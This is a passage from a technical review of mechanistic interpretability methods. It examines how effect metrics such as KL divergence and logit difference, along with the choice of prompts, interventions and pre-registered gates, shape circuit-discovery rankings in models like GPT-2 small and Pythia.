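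*Beyond Patching* ranked attention heads with both versions of EAP-IG, among other methods, on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On three of the GPT-2 tasks, including one about predicting pronouns, corrupting the top 5 to 15 heads in either version's ranking produced about 80% of the effect of corrupting all 144. The paper measured these effects with task metrics, so rankings based on KL divergence can identify heads that matter to the task even though KL divergence also counts unrelated changes. One likely reason is that the tasks use closely matched prompts, which have few unrelated differences.

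### Negative heads and the threshold

KL divergence should be able to detect negative components, since removing one changes the output just as removing a helpful one does. In Conmy and colleagues' IOI experiments, it detected them only when the threshold was very small. With $\tau = 0.0575$, ACDC found nine heads, all from the published circuit, but neither of the negative name movers. It found both with $\tau = 0.00398$. When the metric was logit difference, ACDC found neither at any threshold.

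This is probably in part because KL divergence grows with the square of a small logit change. When the circuit still closely matches the model and the correct name's probability is near one half, changing that name's logit by $x$ raises the divergence by about $x^2/8$. A threshold of 0.0575 therefore misses changes smaller than about 0.68, and a threshold of 0.00398 misses those smaller than about 0.18. Cutting the threshold to a fourteenth makes the search only about four times as sensitive. The two negative heads can also compensate for each other, which makes the effect of removing either one smaller.

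The 443 edges that ACDC kept at the smaller threshold also included many that involve heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues consider these heads extraneous and the result far from optimal, although they warn that published circuits may omit important edges. A threshold low enough to keep the negative heads may therefore leave too many candidates to examine by hand.

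Path averaging may not stop KL-based scores from missing important negative heads. Hanna and colleagues select edges by the absolute size of their scores so that strong negative components can enter the circuit. They still suspect that their EAP-IG-KL circuit for word categories may have performed so well because it lacked important negative heads. Neither of the circuits based on real patching scores did as well on that task.

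Recording the logit difference in the same patched runs shows the direction of the effect, which KL divergence does not. If corrupting a head produces a large KL divergence and raises the logit difference, the head is a candidate negative component. If the divergence is large but the logit difference barely moves, the head may be affecting the probabilities of words unrelated to the task.

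## Whether a metric that separates prompts also ranks components correctly

Checking a metric on positives and hard controls before a search is useful only if the result helps predict how good the search will be. The check and the search measure different things. Let $m(x)$ be the metric's value on prompt $x$ in the intact model, and $m_k(x)$ its value after a researcher patches component $k$. Separation compares $m(x)$ between positives and controls, while a ranking orders components by their average effect:

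$$\text{effect of } k = \mathbb{E}\left[m_k(x) - m(x)\right]$$

A researcher can calculate separation without altering any component, so good separation doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of components. It might still make one more likely, but that has to be tested.

### How far different metrics agree

If all the usual metrics picked out the same components, the choice between them would hardly matter. Zhang and Nanda tested this on the IOI task by corrupting the prompts in four ways and scoring every patch with three metrics. Each cell below gives the number of name movers (out of 3), S-inhibition heads (out of 4) and negative name movers (out of 2) that they detected:

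| Corruption | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Noise on the second "John" | 1, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2 |
| First two names replaced | 3, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Noise on the first two names | 3, 0, 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |

In the first row, logit difference and KL divergence produced the same list of heads. In the third, KL divergence missed both negative heads. But the prompts mattered at least as much as the metric. When logit difference was used for both rows, only three of the nine heads found appeared in both lists. Validating logit difference would not have shown which list was more complete.

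The metrics agreed less on the other tasks. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, logit difference detected seven heads, KL divergence three and probability two. Only three of the seven heads belong to the published circuit, so the longest list was not clearly the best. On the greater-than task with noisy prompts, head 6.1 counted as helpful under probability and KL divergence but harmful under logit difference.

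*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) found partial agreement between two metrics. Of the heads selected by either metric, 56.4% were selected by both. The figure for layers was 69.9%, but a comparison involving random patching reached 42.4% for layers, so the agreement on layers is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Overlap between lists doesn't show which list is right. Conmy and colleagues addressed that question by scoring three search methods against published circuits. These were ACDC, the older method that scores every component once from gradients, and subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Each cell gives the AUROC for identifying the circuit's connections, first with KL divergence and then with the metric from earlier work on the task:

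| Task | ACDC | One-off gradient scores | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Greater-than | 0.85, 0.46 | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| IOI | 0.87, 0.59 | 0.79, 0.84 | 0.82, 0.71 |

The task metric made ACDC much worse on two tasks and hardly changed it on the third. Conmy and colleagues say the task metric helped ACDC on the documentation task, but it raised ACDC's AUROC there (from 0.91 to 0.93) only when they replaced deleted activations with zeros instead of activations from corrupted prompts. The one-off gradient scores improved slightly with the task metric on all three tasks. The best metric in these experiments therefore depended on the search method.

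### A 25-fold gap between two scores

Two metrics can also disagree about the same components in the same run. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) switched off nine heads in Pythia 1B on ordinary text and compared the effect with that of switching off each of five random groups of nine heads. The effect was 1.95 standard deviations from the random-group average when measured by the loss (minus the log probability of the correct token), but 52.5 standard deviations from it when measured by the correct token's logit.

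Xu attributes the gap to redundancy, with later layers partly making up for the missing heads. The raw numbers suggest a simpler explanation for much of it. The loss on a prompt is:

$$\text{loss} = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_{\text{correct}}$$

Removing the heads lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 on average but raised the loss by only 0.05. The loss is the log-sum-exp of all the logits minus the correct token's logit, so the log-sum-exp must have fallen by 2.95 on average. This means the logits of competing tokens fell by about as much as the correct token's. The softmax cancels any shift that all the logits share, so nearly all of the fall in the correct token's logit had no effect on its average log probability.

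The heads still matter, because top-1 accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, but the correct token's logit alone greatly exaggerates their importance. The same weakness lets a head rank high for raising every name's logit equally.

Xu's results also show how standardising effects can change their order. Removing one group of heads from another model, OLMo 1B, raised the loss by 1.85 in one test, and removing a different group raised it by 1.44 in another. The first effect was 1.8 standard deviations from its random controls and the second was 36, so a ranking by standardised score would put the smaller effect far ahead. The scores differ this much because the random groups in the second test had much more consistent effects.

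### What agreement can show

Agreement between two metrics is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two different metrics while studying how models follow instructions such as "answer in capital letters". They copied components from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base version. One metric was the KL divergence from the tuned model's output. The other measured the model's internal state along a direction they derived by comparing prompts with and without the instruction. The two metrics gave qualitatively similar patterns for the later layers.

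The agreement between the two metrics makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of its formula. However, both metrics were computed from the same pair of models, prompts and interventions. The tuned model may differ from the base model in style or confidence as well as in following the instruction. A component that transfers one of these other differences could score well on both metrics. Sun and colleagues also removed or restored their selected components and had a program check whether the answers obeyed the instruction. That test is better evidence than the agreement because it measures the behaviour itself.

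Zhang and Nanda's results include a case where agreement between metrics was misleading. When they added noise to the second "John", head 0.10 wrongly appeared harmful under probability, and it also had a negative effect under KL divergence and, less strongly, under logit difference. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupted the early layers. If so, all three metrics correctly measured the output of a model that was no longer working normally, and a fourth metric would not have exposed the problem.

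Comparing metrics by their results is more informative than comparing them by overlap. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) builds models of intermediate size by patching layers of a large model into a smaller one. It chooses the layers by KL divergence, by perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) or by the cosine similarity of the two models' last layers. The first two criteria produced clearly better models than the third. The performance of the finished models provided an independent standard for judging the metrics. Most searches for mechanisms lack such a standard, which is why published circuits are so important in this debate.

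### Good separation with a bad ranking

A metric can separate prompts well without ranking components correctly. In IOI, the probability of the correct name separates clean prompts from corrupted ones very well because corruption pushes it almost to zero, but this also makes negative heads hard to detect. Zhang and Nanda detected fewer negative name movers when they used corruptions that pushed the probability lower, so the metric became worse at finding these heads as it separated the prompts better.

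A metric that separates prompts well can still rank components poorly with some search methods. On greater-than prompts, GPT-2 small gave valid years 84 percentage points more total probability than invalid ones. Conmy and colleagues used this difference as their task metric, which should easily distinguish these prompts from ones where the model has no such preference. With this metric, the AUROC for finding the circuit was 0.81 using subnetwork probing but 0.46 using ACDC, slightly worse than chance. How well the metric separates prompts doesn't depend on the search method, so it can't explain the gap in AUROC.

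Published circuits are imperfect references, so some of these scores may be too harsh. That problem doesn't apply to two other models in the same study. Conmy and colleagues also tested two tiny transformers made with tracr, a compiler that converts a written program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit is known exactly. One reverses a list. The metric was the distance between the model's output and the correct reversed list. This distance is zero for a right answer and positive for any wrong one, so it separates the two perfectly.

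With the same metric, ACDC's AUROC was 0.20 when activations were replaced with those from a different list and 1.00 when they were replaced with zeros. On IOI with KL divergence, however, using zeros lowered ACDC's score from 0.87 to 0.54. The first comparison shows only that a perfect metric can produce either a perfect or a very poor result, depending on the intervention.

The choice of prompts can also make a component undetectable by any metric. The tracr models contain components that depend only on an item's position in the list. Position is normally the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so patching such a component replaces its activation with an identical one. The researchers had to randomise the position information in the corrupted inputs before any search could find these components.

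### Poor separation with a real effect

A metric that fails the separation check can still reveal a real effect. In this constructed example, each positive has a matched control, and patching one component lowers every positive's score by exactly 1:

| Pair | Positive, intact | Positive, patched | Change | Control, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | −1 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | −1 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
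| 4 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −5 | −6 | −1 | −6 |

The positive prompt has the higher score in 13 of the 25 positive-control comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.52. The scores have a standard deviation of about 7 across prompts, which would hide a change of 1 between two separate sets of prompts. But patching compares each prompt with itself, so this variation cancels. The change is the same every time and is easy to detect.

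The researcher can conclude that the component affects this number on these prompts, but not that it contributes to the behaviour, because the number is about as high when the behaviour is absent. For example, if the behaviour is refusal and the number is the log probability that the answer begins with "I", a component that makes first-person openings slightly more likely could produce this table even if it has nothing to do with refusing.

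Also patching the controls would help settle this. If their scores fall by 1 too, the component probably affects something that positives and controls share. If their scores don't change, the effect is specific to the positives, and the metric carries information about them that the original comparison didn't show. The component might still be responding to some other difference between the two sets, so it still matters how closely the controls match the positives.

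The example also suggests a better version of the separation check. Suppose every positive scored exactly 1 above its own control, with the same wide variation between pairs. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7, the AUROC over all possible comparisons would be only:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{7\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.54$$

Yet the positive would score higher than its control in every matched pair. Some names or topics may have higher scores than others, and comparing matched pairs removes that variation. A researcher with matched prompts should therefore report how often the positive scores higher than its control, as well as the usual AUROC.

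A metric can reveal relevant components even when it does not separate the prompts within each pair. If the behaviour activates a helpful head that adds 2 to the score and a negative head that subtracts 2, positives and controls will have equal scores, but patching either head alone would still change the score. The researcher would have to use the raw changes, because the recovered fraction divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, which is zero here. Exact cancellation is probably rare, but negative heads make partial cancellation common enough to matter.

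### A patch that creates its own effect

Some errors would remain even if the metric measured the behaviour perfectly. One can arise when researchers patch only part of a component's activation, which is a long list of numbers. Many researchers believe that models store concepts as directions in the space of those numbers. To test a direction, they replace the activation's value along it and leave everything else unchanged.

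Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output in the expected way even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. The illusion needs two ingredients. The first is a disconnected direction, which differs between the two prompts but has no influence on the output. The second is a dormant direction, which could influence the output but has the same value on both prompts. Neither would have any effect if patched alone. The misleading direction is a mixture of the two:

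$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

For example, suppose the disconnected value is 4 on prompt A and −4 on prompt B, while the dormant value is 0 on both. Writing each activation as (disconnected, dormant), a patch from A into B along $v$ works as follows:

1. The position along $v$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$ for A and $-4/\sqrt{2}$ for B, so the patch must move B by $8/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$.
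2. Moving that distance along $v$ adds 4 to both values.
3. B's activation changes from (−4, 0) to (0, 4).

The dormant value is now 4, which neither prompt produces. If each unit adds 1 to the logit difference, the patch raises that difference by 4. Replacing the whole activation would have given (4, 0) and left the output unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in GPT-2 small, using gradient descent to search for the direction whose patch changes the output most effectively. The search found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name in IOI sentences, although that layer contributes very little to the published circuit. This kind of search is especially prone to the illusion because it rewards any direction that changes the output. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role, so they do not reject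 patching along directions altogether.

Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that the model represents the position in that layer through two directions whose effects normally cancel, though they accept that this description is mathematically equivalent. Their argument suggests that a suitable pair of directions will exist in almost any MLP layer between two components that exchange the information, and it would be strange for the model to store the same unused information in all of them.

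They also showed that a simple change to a layer's weights can alter a fact in the same way, whether or not the layer stores that fact. A successful edit is therefore weaker evidence about where a model stores a fact than it appears.

Logit difference is accurate in all of these cases, because the output really does change. A comparison with patching the whole component, or independent knowledge of the circuit, exposes the problem.

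### Interactions that single patches miss

A sweep is also limited because it patches one component at a time. A head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference when patched alone may add a different amount once another head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out which interactions single patches can't reveal.

Suppose head A's output is $a$, head B's is $b$, and B normally copies A, so $b = a$. Both are zero on the clean prompt. Here are two possible formulas for how the logit difference depends on them:

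| Experiment | $a$ | $b$ | $a + b$ | $a + b + a(b - a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A and let B respond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B alone | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The extra term is zero whenever B copies A or A keeps its clean value. Single patches produce only these two cases, so no number of them can distinguish the formulas, but patching both heads together can.

Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single patches leave undetermined if the true formula could contain any product of up to three outputs. For $k$ components with straight-line connections, such a formula has $\binom{k+3}{3}$ independent coefficients, and single patches can determine only $1 + 3k$ combinations of them:

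$$\text{undetermined share} = 1 - \frac{1+3k}{\binom{k+3}{3}}$$

With two components, 3 of 10 dimensions (30.0%) remain undetermined. With five, 40 of 56 (71.4%) do. These percentages are shares of a set of possible formulas, not the share of interactions that patching misses in a real model, where many interactions may be tiny or absent.

Real connections are also less simple. If the connection involves normalisation, the smallest hidden term multiplies five values instead of two, and with a softmax no such term stays completely hidden. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches always showed at least some trace of the formulas that Kadu and colleagues considered. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that Kadu and colleagues predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components together.

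To measure an interaction directly, they changed an upstream head's output to $u$ and a downstream head's output to $v$, with 0 standing for the clean output of each. If $Y$ is the logit difference, the interaction is the downstream head's effect after the upstream change minus its effect before:

$$T = \big[Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)\big] - \big[Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)\big]$$

The researchers ran this test on S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. In the median run, the root-mean-square interaction over the tested combinations was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Individual interactions could be much larger, with a median maximum of 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits the researchers had set beforehand. They still treat the result as exploratory because most interactions for the comparison heads were too close to numerical noise for a reliable comparison.

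The 2.62% figure is encouraging but limited in scope. The researchers fixed the name mover's output, so they did not test the main connection between S-inhibition heads and the name mover in the published circuit, which is that S-inhibition heads change what the name mover writes. The result is therefore compatible with the large interaction that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found for head 9.9 when they compared the two directions of patching. Their comparison changed the whole model's context and let other heads respond, including those that can take over from a missing name mover.

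Kadu and colleagues also could not predict the interaction between two components from the results of patching each one alone. A formula they fitted to those results had a median error of 7.45 logits, while assuming no interaction gave an error of 0.010. Researchers who need to know whether two effects are additive have to patch both components together, which takes two extra measurements for each combination.

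### Which check predicts a good ranking

Known-component checks should predict whether a metric ranks components correctly better than separation or damage controls do, because only they measure the quality of a ranking. Known-component checks test the metric together with the prompts, the intervention and the search method, all of which changed the results above. They can also expose errors outside the metric. For example, Makelov and colleagues could recognise their misleading direction partly because earlier work on the circuit had found that the layer contributed little.

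A metric that ranks components correctly on one task may not do so on another. ACDC with logit difference had an AUROC of 0.97 on the documentation task but 0.59 on IOI. With KL divergence, the AUROC fell less, from 0.98 to 0.87. A check against known components is therefore more convincing if it covers several tasks, including at least one with negative components.

Separation still helps to establish that a ranking concerns the behaviour and not some surface feature of the prompts. A metric that can't distinguish refusals from friendly answers may rank components accurately for their effect on the word "I", which is the wrong ranking for a study of refusal. Damage controls help to identify components that rank high only because patching them breaks the model, but they can't reveal components that the search has missed.

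Nobody in the studies above measured how well each check predicts ranking quality across many tasks. A benchmark with known circuits could do so in four steps:

1. Choose many combinations of metric, prompts, intervention and search method.
2. Score each combination on separation and damage controls for a given task, and on known-component checks for all the other tasks.
3. Run the search on the given task and measure how many of the top components belong to its circuit.
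4. Repeat this for every task, and calculate how well each check predicted the results.

The benchmark should include some deliberately poor metrics, such as the logit of an unrelated word. If every metric separates the prompts almost perfectly, separation will appear not to predict which metrics rank components correctly, but only because it hardly varies.

The known circuits used to check a metric's rankings need to come from several sources. Compiled models have exact circuits, but they are small and may lack the backup and negative heads that cause problems in language models. Trained models with known components are a compromise between the two. For *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. Before running their search, they removed components to confirm that the two rules used different groups of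 them in six of the models.

The same study shows why a single answer key may be too strict for language models. Its searches produced 75 circuits in five Pythia models. Many had different connections, but the circuits appeared to carry out the same computation. In every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A search that finds a working alternative should not count as a failure, so the benchmark should also test whether the selected components can do the task.

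How closely two rankings appear to agree also depends on the score used to compare them. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, attribution patching and full patching ordered the complete list of heads rather differently, yet the correlation between their effect sizes was 0.98. Most researchers study only the top of a ranking, so the share of correct components there matters more than the order of the rest.

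Such a benchmark would need more tasks than current ones provide. If a check correlated at 0.5 with ranking quality across 12 independent tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8. With 40 tasks, it would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. The *MIB* benchmark has four tasks, so it could reveal severe failures but couldn't reliably show which check predicts ranking quality.

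## Rules that require a metric to pass a check before the search

Until a large enough benchmark shows whether separation predicts good rankings, a rule that demands the check has to rest on an argument. Such a rule is a *gate*: researchers fix it in advance, and it stops an analysis or excludes a result unless a stated check succeeds. The argument for a gate on effect metrics has four premises:

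1. A ranking inherits whatever the metric measures.
2. A metric that cannot tell positives from hard controls measures something other than the behaviour.
3. The check is cheap compared with the search.
4. Researchers who run the check after seeing the ranking can easily bend it.

The third and fourth premises are the more open to dispute, especially in exploratory work.

The first is almost true by definition, because the only information a sweep uses about the behaviour is how the metric changes for each component. The reversals that Geng and colleagues found, in which the worse of two circuits scored higher, occurred without any search. The rival circuits came from controlled edits to circuits that people had already identified, so even a search that reliably found the highest score would have picked the wrong one. A check on the intact model would not have caught the part of this problem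 that came from the intervention.

The second premise is too strong. A metric can score positives and controls alike and still respond to a component that matters, for instance when a helpful head and a negative head cancel out. But a failed check does show that a high score is not evidence of the behaviour, because the score is just as high without it. The argument needs only the weaker premise that, after a failed check, the researcher has no grounds for treating the ranking as a ranking for that behaviour.

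### How whitespace made early layers look mathematical

*Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a common test of which layers a task relies on. Researchers disturb a model's early layers, then its late layers, and compare how much accuracy the model loses on two collections of text. Li and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, and Wikitext, a set of encyclopedia articles. In either the first or the last third of the layers, they moved each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average at that position in the text. They counted how often the model's top choice was the correct token three places beyond the visible text.

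If $D$ is the accuracy lost, their measure is:

$$\text{interaction} = \big[D_{\text{early}}(\text{maths}) - D_{\text{early}}(\text{prose})\big] - \big[D_{\text{late}}(\text{maths}) - D_{\text{late}}(\text{prose})\big]$$

A positive value suggests that early layers matter more for mathematics than for prose, relative to late layers. The value was positive in all five models tested, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A researcher could easily have taken this agreement as confirmation that early layers specialise in mathematics.

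For three of the models, Li and colleagues then sorted the tokens to be predicted into whitespace, numbers, punctuation, function words such as "the", and content words. They repeated the calculation for each type:

| Tokens counted | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
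| All, reweighted to Wikitext's mix of types | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.007 |

None of the other four types had a positive value in any of the three models, and leaving out whitespace reversed the sign in all three. Reweighting to Wikitext's lower share of whitespace reversed it in only two, because whitespace's effect in Gemma was still large enough to outweigh the rest.

Whitespace tokens occur because tokenizers split phrases such as "The answer is 9" so that the space before the number is a separate token. They made up 8% to 10% of the tokens to be predicted in GSM8K and under 3% in Wikitext. In Qwen, they contribute 0.042 (their 8.1% share multiplied by 0.518), and the other four types together contribute −0.021. The five types therefore account for 0.021 of the overall 0.025, and most of the remaining 0.004 comes from the difference in mix between the two collections.

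The positive value came from disturbing the late layers. This raised accuracy on GSM8K's whitespace from about 2% to between 79% and 95%, because the disturbed models predicted a space at 70% to 91% of all positions in GSM8K, whatever the correct token was. The formula counts this gain as negative damage and subtracts it, which produces a large positive number. The early layers' contribution to the whitespace result was negative in all three models.

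Wikitext was therefore an easy control. It differs from GSM8K in the types of token the model has to predict as well as in subject, and the difference in token types produced the result. A harder control would have matched GSM8K's mix of token types.

The whitespace effect is robust. It appeared in every quarter of the texts, at every strength of disturbance except the weakest, and when Li and colleagues scored the correct token's logit minus its strongest competitor's. The reversal is less general. When they used log probability instead of accuracy, the overall value was already negative in Qwen, and in Llama the reweighted average of the other types stayed slightly positive, at +0.06. When they blended each layer's output with its output on another text instead of with the average, the effect three tokens ahead almost disappeared. These results undermine one way of measuring specialisation,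 but they leave open whether early layers matter more for mathematics.

Matching token types would not have been enough for every version of the test. Li and colleagues found a small positive effect for content words in five models, between +0.009 and +0.015, when they used the second kind of disturbance and ordinary next-token prediction. The undisturbed models already predicted more of GSM8K's content words correctly, so they had more correct answers to lose. Adjusting for this reduced the effect to between −0.003 and +0.003, which was indistinguishable from zero.

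### A screen that needs no model

Li and colleagues also devised a screen that flags risky pairs of text collections before anyone runs a model. It uses only a tokenizer and compares three properties: how often the token to be predicted is whitespace, the average token length in characters, and the overall mix of token types. A pair is high-risk if the first collection has at least 4.5 percentage points more whitespace, its tokens are on average at least 0.50 characters shorter, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the mixes, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at least 0.01. A pair is low-risk if the whitespace gap is at most 2 points and the length gap is at most 0.35 characters, in either direction.

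Each label predicts how strongly whitespace will dominate the result once researchers run the models. Li and colleagues tested this on five new pairs with a high or low label, in three models each, and all 15 results fell in the predicted range. Across every pair they had broken down by token type, leaving out whitespace reversed all 14 positive results for pairs with a high or medium label, and 2 of 10 for the others.

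This record is good, but it rests on little evidence. The 15 results come from five pairs, and running three models on the same texts doesn't provide three independent tests. Li and colleagues fixed the labelling rule before they saw results for the new pairs. But they chose the output thresholds, which define a correct prediction, after seeing the calibration results, so they describe the evaluation as exploratory. The exact thresholds probably matter little, since any main cut-off from 0.13 to 0.65 would have given the same outcome for the first nine results.

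The calibration data are a bigger weakness, because the 11 results came from only three pairs. The whitespace gap had almost no correlation with the measured effect across all 11 results (0.09), but the correlation was 0.96 without the pair that included computer code. The screen treats code as a separate case because whitespace in code is mostly line breaks and indentation, which carry meaning. Tables and poetry would need similar care, and the screen can't detect other mismatches, such as one text being easier to predict.

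### Gates that stop a study

A screen like this can act as a gate on a whole study if researchers agree not to run a high-risk pair without breaking the result down by token type. Other gates at this level check that the model shows the behaviour. *Test, then Route* studies how models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". It analyses a model in a given language only if the model answered at least 85% of the prompts correctly. All 18 combinations of model and language passed, with accuracies from 92.6% to 100%.

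Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, set aside a measurement because its metric failed a check. They were studying how closely a model's predictions match those calculated exactly from the rules of probability. In one test, they asked the model whether a value would exceed a threshold and scored the logits of "Yes" and "No". The scores did not match the correct probabilities, which they could calculate. Copying the final layer's activations from one run to another did reproduce the first run's output, so the intervention was working. They concluded that the problem was the question and called it an "interface mismatch".

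They then measured the same ability by giving the model a plain list of numbers and scoring its prediction of the next digit. After 100 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's average prediction had a correlation of 0.988 with the ideal one. If they had used the Yes/No score to search for components, the ranking might have reflected how the model handles that question format rather than the ability itself. They could make this check because they knew the correct probabilities, which are rarely known for behaviours such as refusal or flattery, so metrics for those behaviours have to be checked with hard controls instead.

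### Gates that stop a claim

Some rules let researchers search however they like but restrict what they can conclude. AutoMechInterp's *The Benchmark Contract* implements such a rule in software. Discovery tools can generate hypotheses, but each hypothesis must pass a fixed evaluator to be accepted. The evaluator checks causal evidence, negative controls, robustness, sensitivity to the choice of method, statistics, and where the data came from. Because the criteria don't change, researchers can also see whether the quality of claims improves over time.

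This check comes after the search, so it can't prevent a search from being wasted on a bad metric. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes a lighter version, in which a language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and looks for evidence on each item of a checklist. This can detect when a paper reports no controls, but it relies on the paper's own account of how demanding any controls were.

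The check can also apply to the baseline in a comparison. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, by Mayner at the interpretability company Goodfire, compares ways of grouping small pieces of a network's weights into mechanisms. Coactivation, the established approach, groups pieces that matter on the same inputs, while the new one, Fisher cosine, compares how the pieces affect the output. Before the main experiment, Mayner declared that coactivation would count as a working baseline only if it could distinguish pairs of pieces in the same mechanism from other pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.60.

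On 27 artificial networks with known groupings, Fisher cosine scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, while binary coactivation scored −0.0007. Mayner did not count this as a win over a working baseline, because coactivation's AUROC was only 0.4736, where 0.5 is chance. On 20 published networks, the continuous version of coactivation passed the check with an AUROC of 0.997. It scored 0.99 for grouping, while Fisher cosine scored −0.01.

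Mayner's results also show that passing an AUROC check at 0.60 guarantees little. On the published networks, a method with an AUROC of 0.71 grouped the pieces no better than chance, and one with an AUROC of 0.94 scored only 0.25 on grouping. Telling pairs apart is a different task from assembling pieces into groups, just as separating prompts differs from ranking components.

Kadu and colleagues required their claims about interactions between heads in GPT-2 small to pass validity checks. For their replication on new prompts, they registered five checks before collecting data. One required them to reproduce earlier measurements to within 0.0001 logits. Another required at least half of the main runs and five of the eight sentence templates to remain usable.

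The check for numerical noise changed their conclusion. They repeated every measurement in reverse order and with a different batch size, which should change the results only through rounding errors. They counted a group of heads as measurable only if the interactions in at least 90% of its runs were more than ten times larger than this noise. The heads from the published circuit exceeded that threshold in all 281 runs, but the comparison heads exceeded it in only 111 of 268. The typical interaction was about 50 times larger for the published heads, but the comparison remained unresolved because the comparison heads fell short of the required 90%. The whole result stayed exploratory because the rule required every criterion to succeed.

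The gate prevented a stronger conclusion from the 50-fold ratio than the experiment could support. Noise made the ratio unreliable, although interactions near the noise level are almost certainly smaller than interactions far above it. The comparison heads are also in earlier layers, so a real difference could reflect their position rather than their role in the circuit.

### Gates that stop a single measurement

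The narrowest rules discard individual results and let the study continue. For example, *Test, then Route* counts a flipped answer only if the two possible answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30. To test this rule, the researchers inserted random vectors of matched size, which produced qualifying flips only about 2% of the time.

Chlon and colleagues derive a formula that shows what researchers miss when they score only a fixed set of answers. Let $b$ be the correct distribution over those answers, $M$ the total probability that the model gives them, and $\bar q$ the model's distribution after rescaling to sum to 1. The model's expected excess loss is:

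$$\text{excess loss} = D(b\,\|\,\bar q) - \log M$$

A score based only on the rescaled probabilities omits the second term, the penalty for probability that went to other words. At $M = 0.999$ this term is 0.001, but at $M = 0.30$ it is 1.2, enough to outweigh most differences between the answers. A threshold of 0.30 is therefore lenient, and researchers who use it should still report $M$.

The threshold also has to suit the task. In the worked example that compared promoting, suppressing and destructive patches, the two names hold 27% of the probability in the clean run, so a threshold of 0.30 would have rejected the model's normal behaviour. Researchers can avoid this by computing $M$ on clean runs before they choose the threshold.

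### Setting a cut-off for AUROC

A cut-off for separation has to allow for sampling error. Hanley and McNeil's standard approximation gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_p$ positives and $n_c$ controls:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_p - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_c - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_p\,n_c}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

With 50 positives, 50 controls and an AUROC of 0.80, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. The standard error is then $\sqrt{4.95/2500}$, or about 0.045, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.71 to 0.89.

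Suppose a researcher sets the cut-off at 0.80 and tests a metric whose true AUROC is 0.80. The measured value is about equally likely to fall on either side, so the decision is close to a coin toss. Adding prompts does not help, because the measured value still centres on the cut-off. The cut-off should instead lie between a value the researcher wants to accept and one they want to reject. These are the chances that two metrics pass, assuming normally distributed errors:

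| Positives and controls | Cut-off | True AUROC 0.80 | True AUROC 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of each | 0.80 | 50% | 3% |
| 50 of each | 0.75 | 87% | 17% |
| 200 of each | 0.80 | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 200 of each | 0.75 | 99% | 3% |

With 50 of each, the researcher must either reject many good metrics or accept some poor ones. With 200 of each and a cut-off of 0.75, both errors are rare.

A low cut-off, such as Mayner's AUROC of 0.60, rejects most metrics that have no signal but passes many weak ones. With 50 examples of each class, a metric with no signal would reach 0.60 about 4% of the time. No single cut-off suits every study, because the same AUROC is stronger evidence when the controls are harder.

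These calculations also assume that the prompts are independent. Fifty prompts written from five templates may provide little more information than five prompts would. Kadu and colleagues allowed for this by judging their replication on its eight templates rather than its 576 planned runs. Li and colleagues similarly resampled whole texts rather than individual tokens to calculate their confidence intervals.

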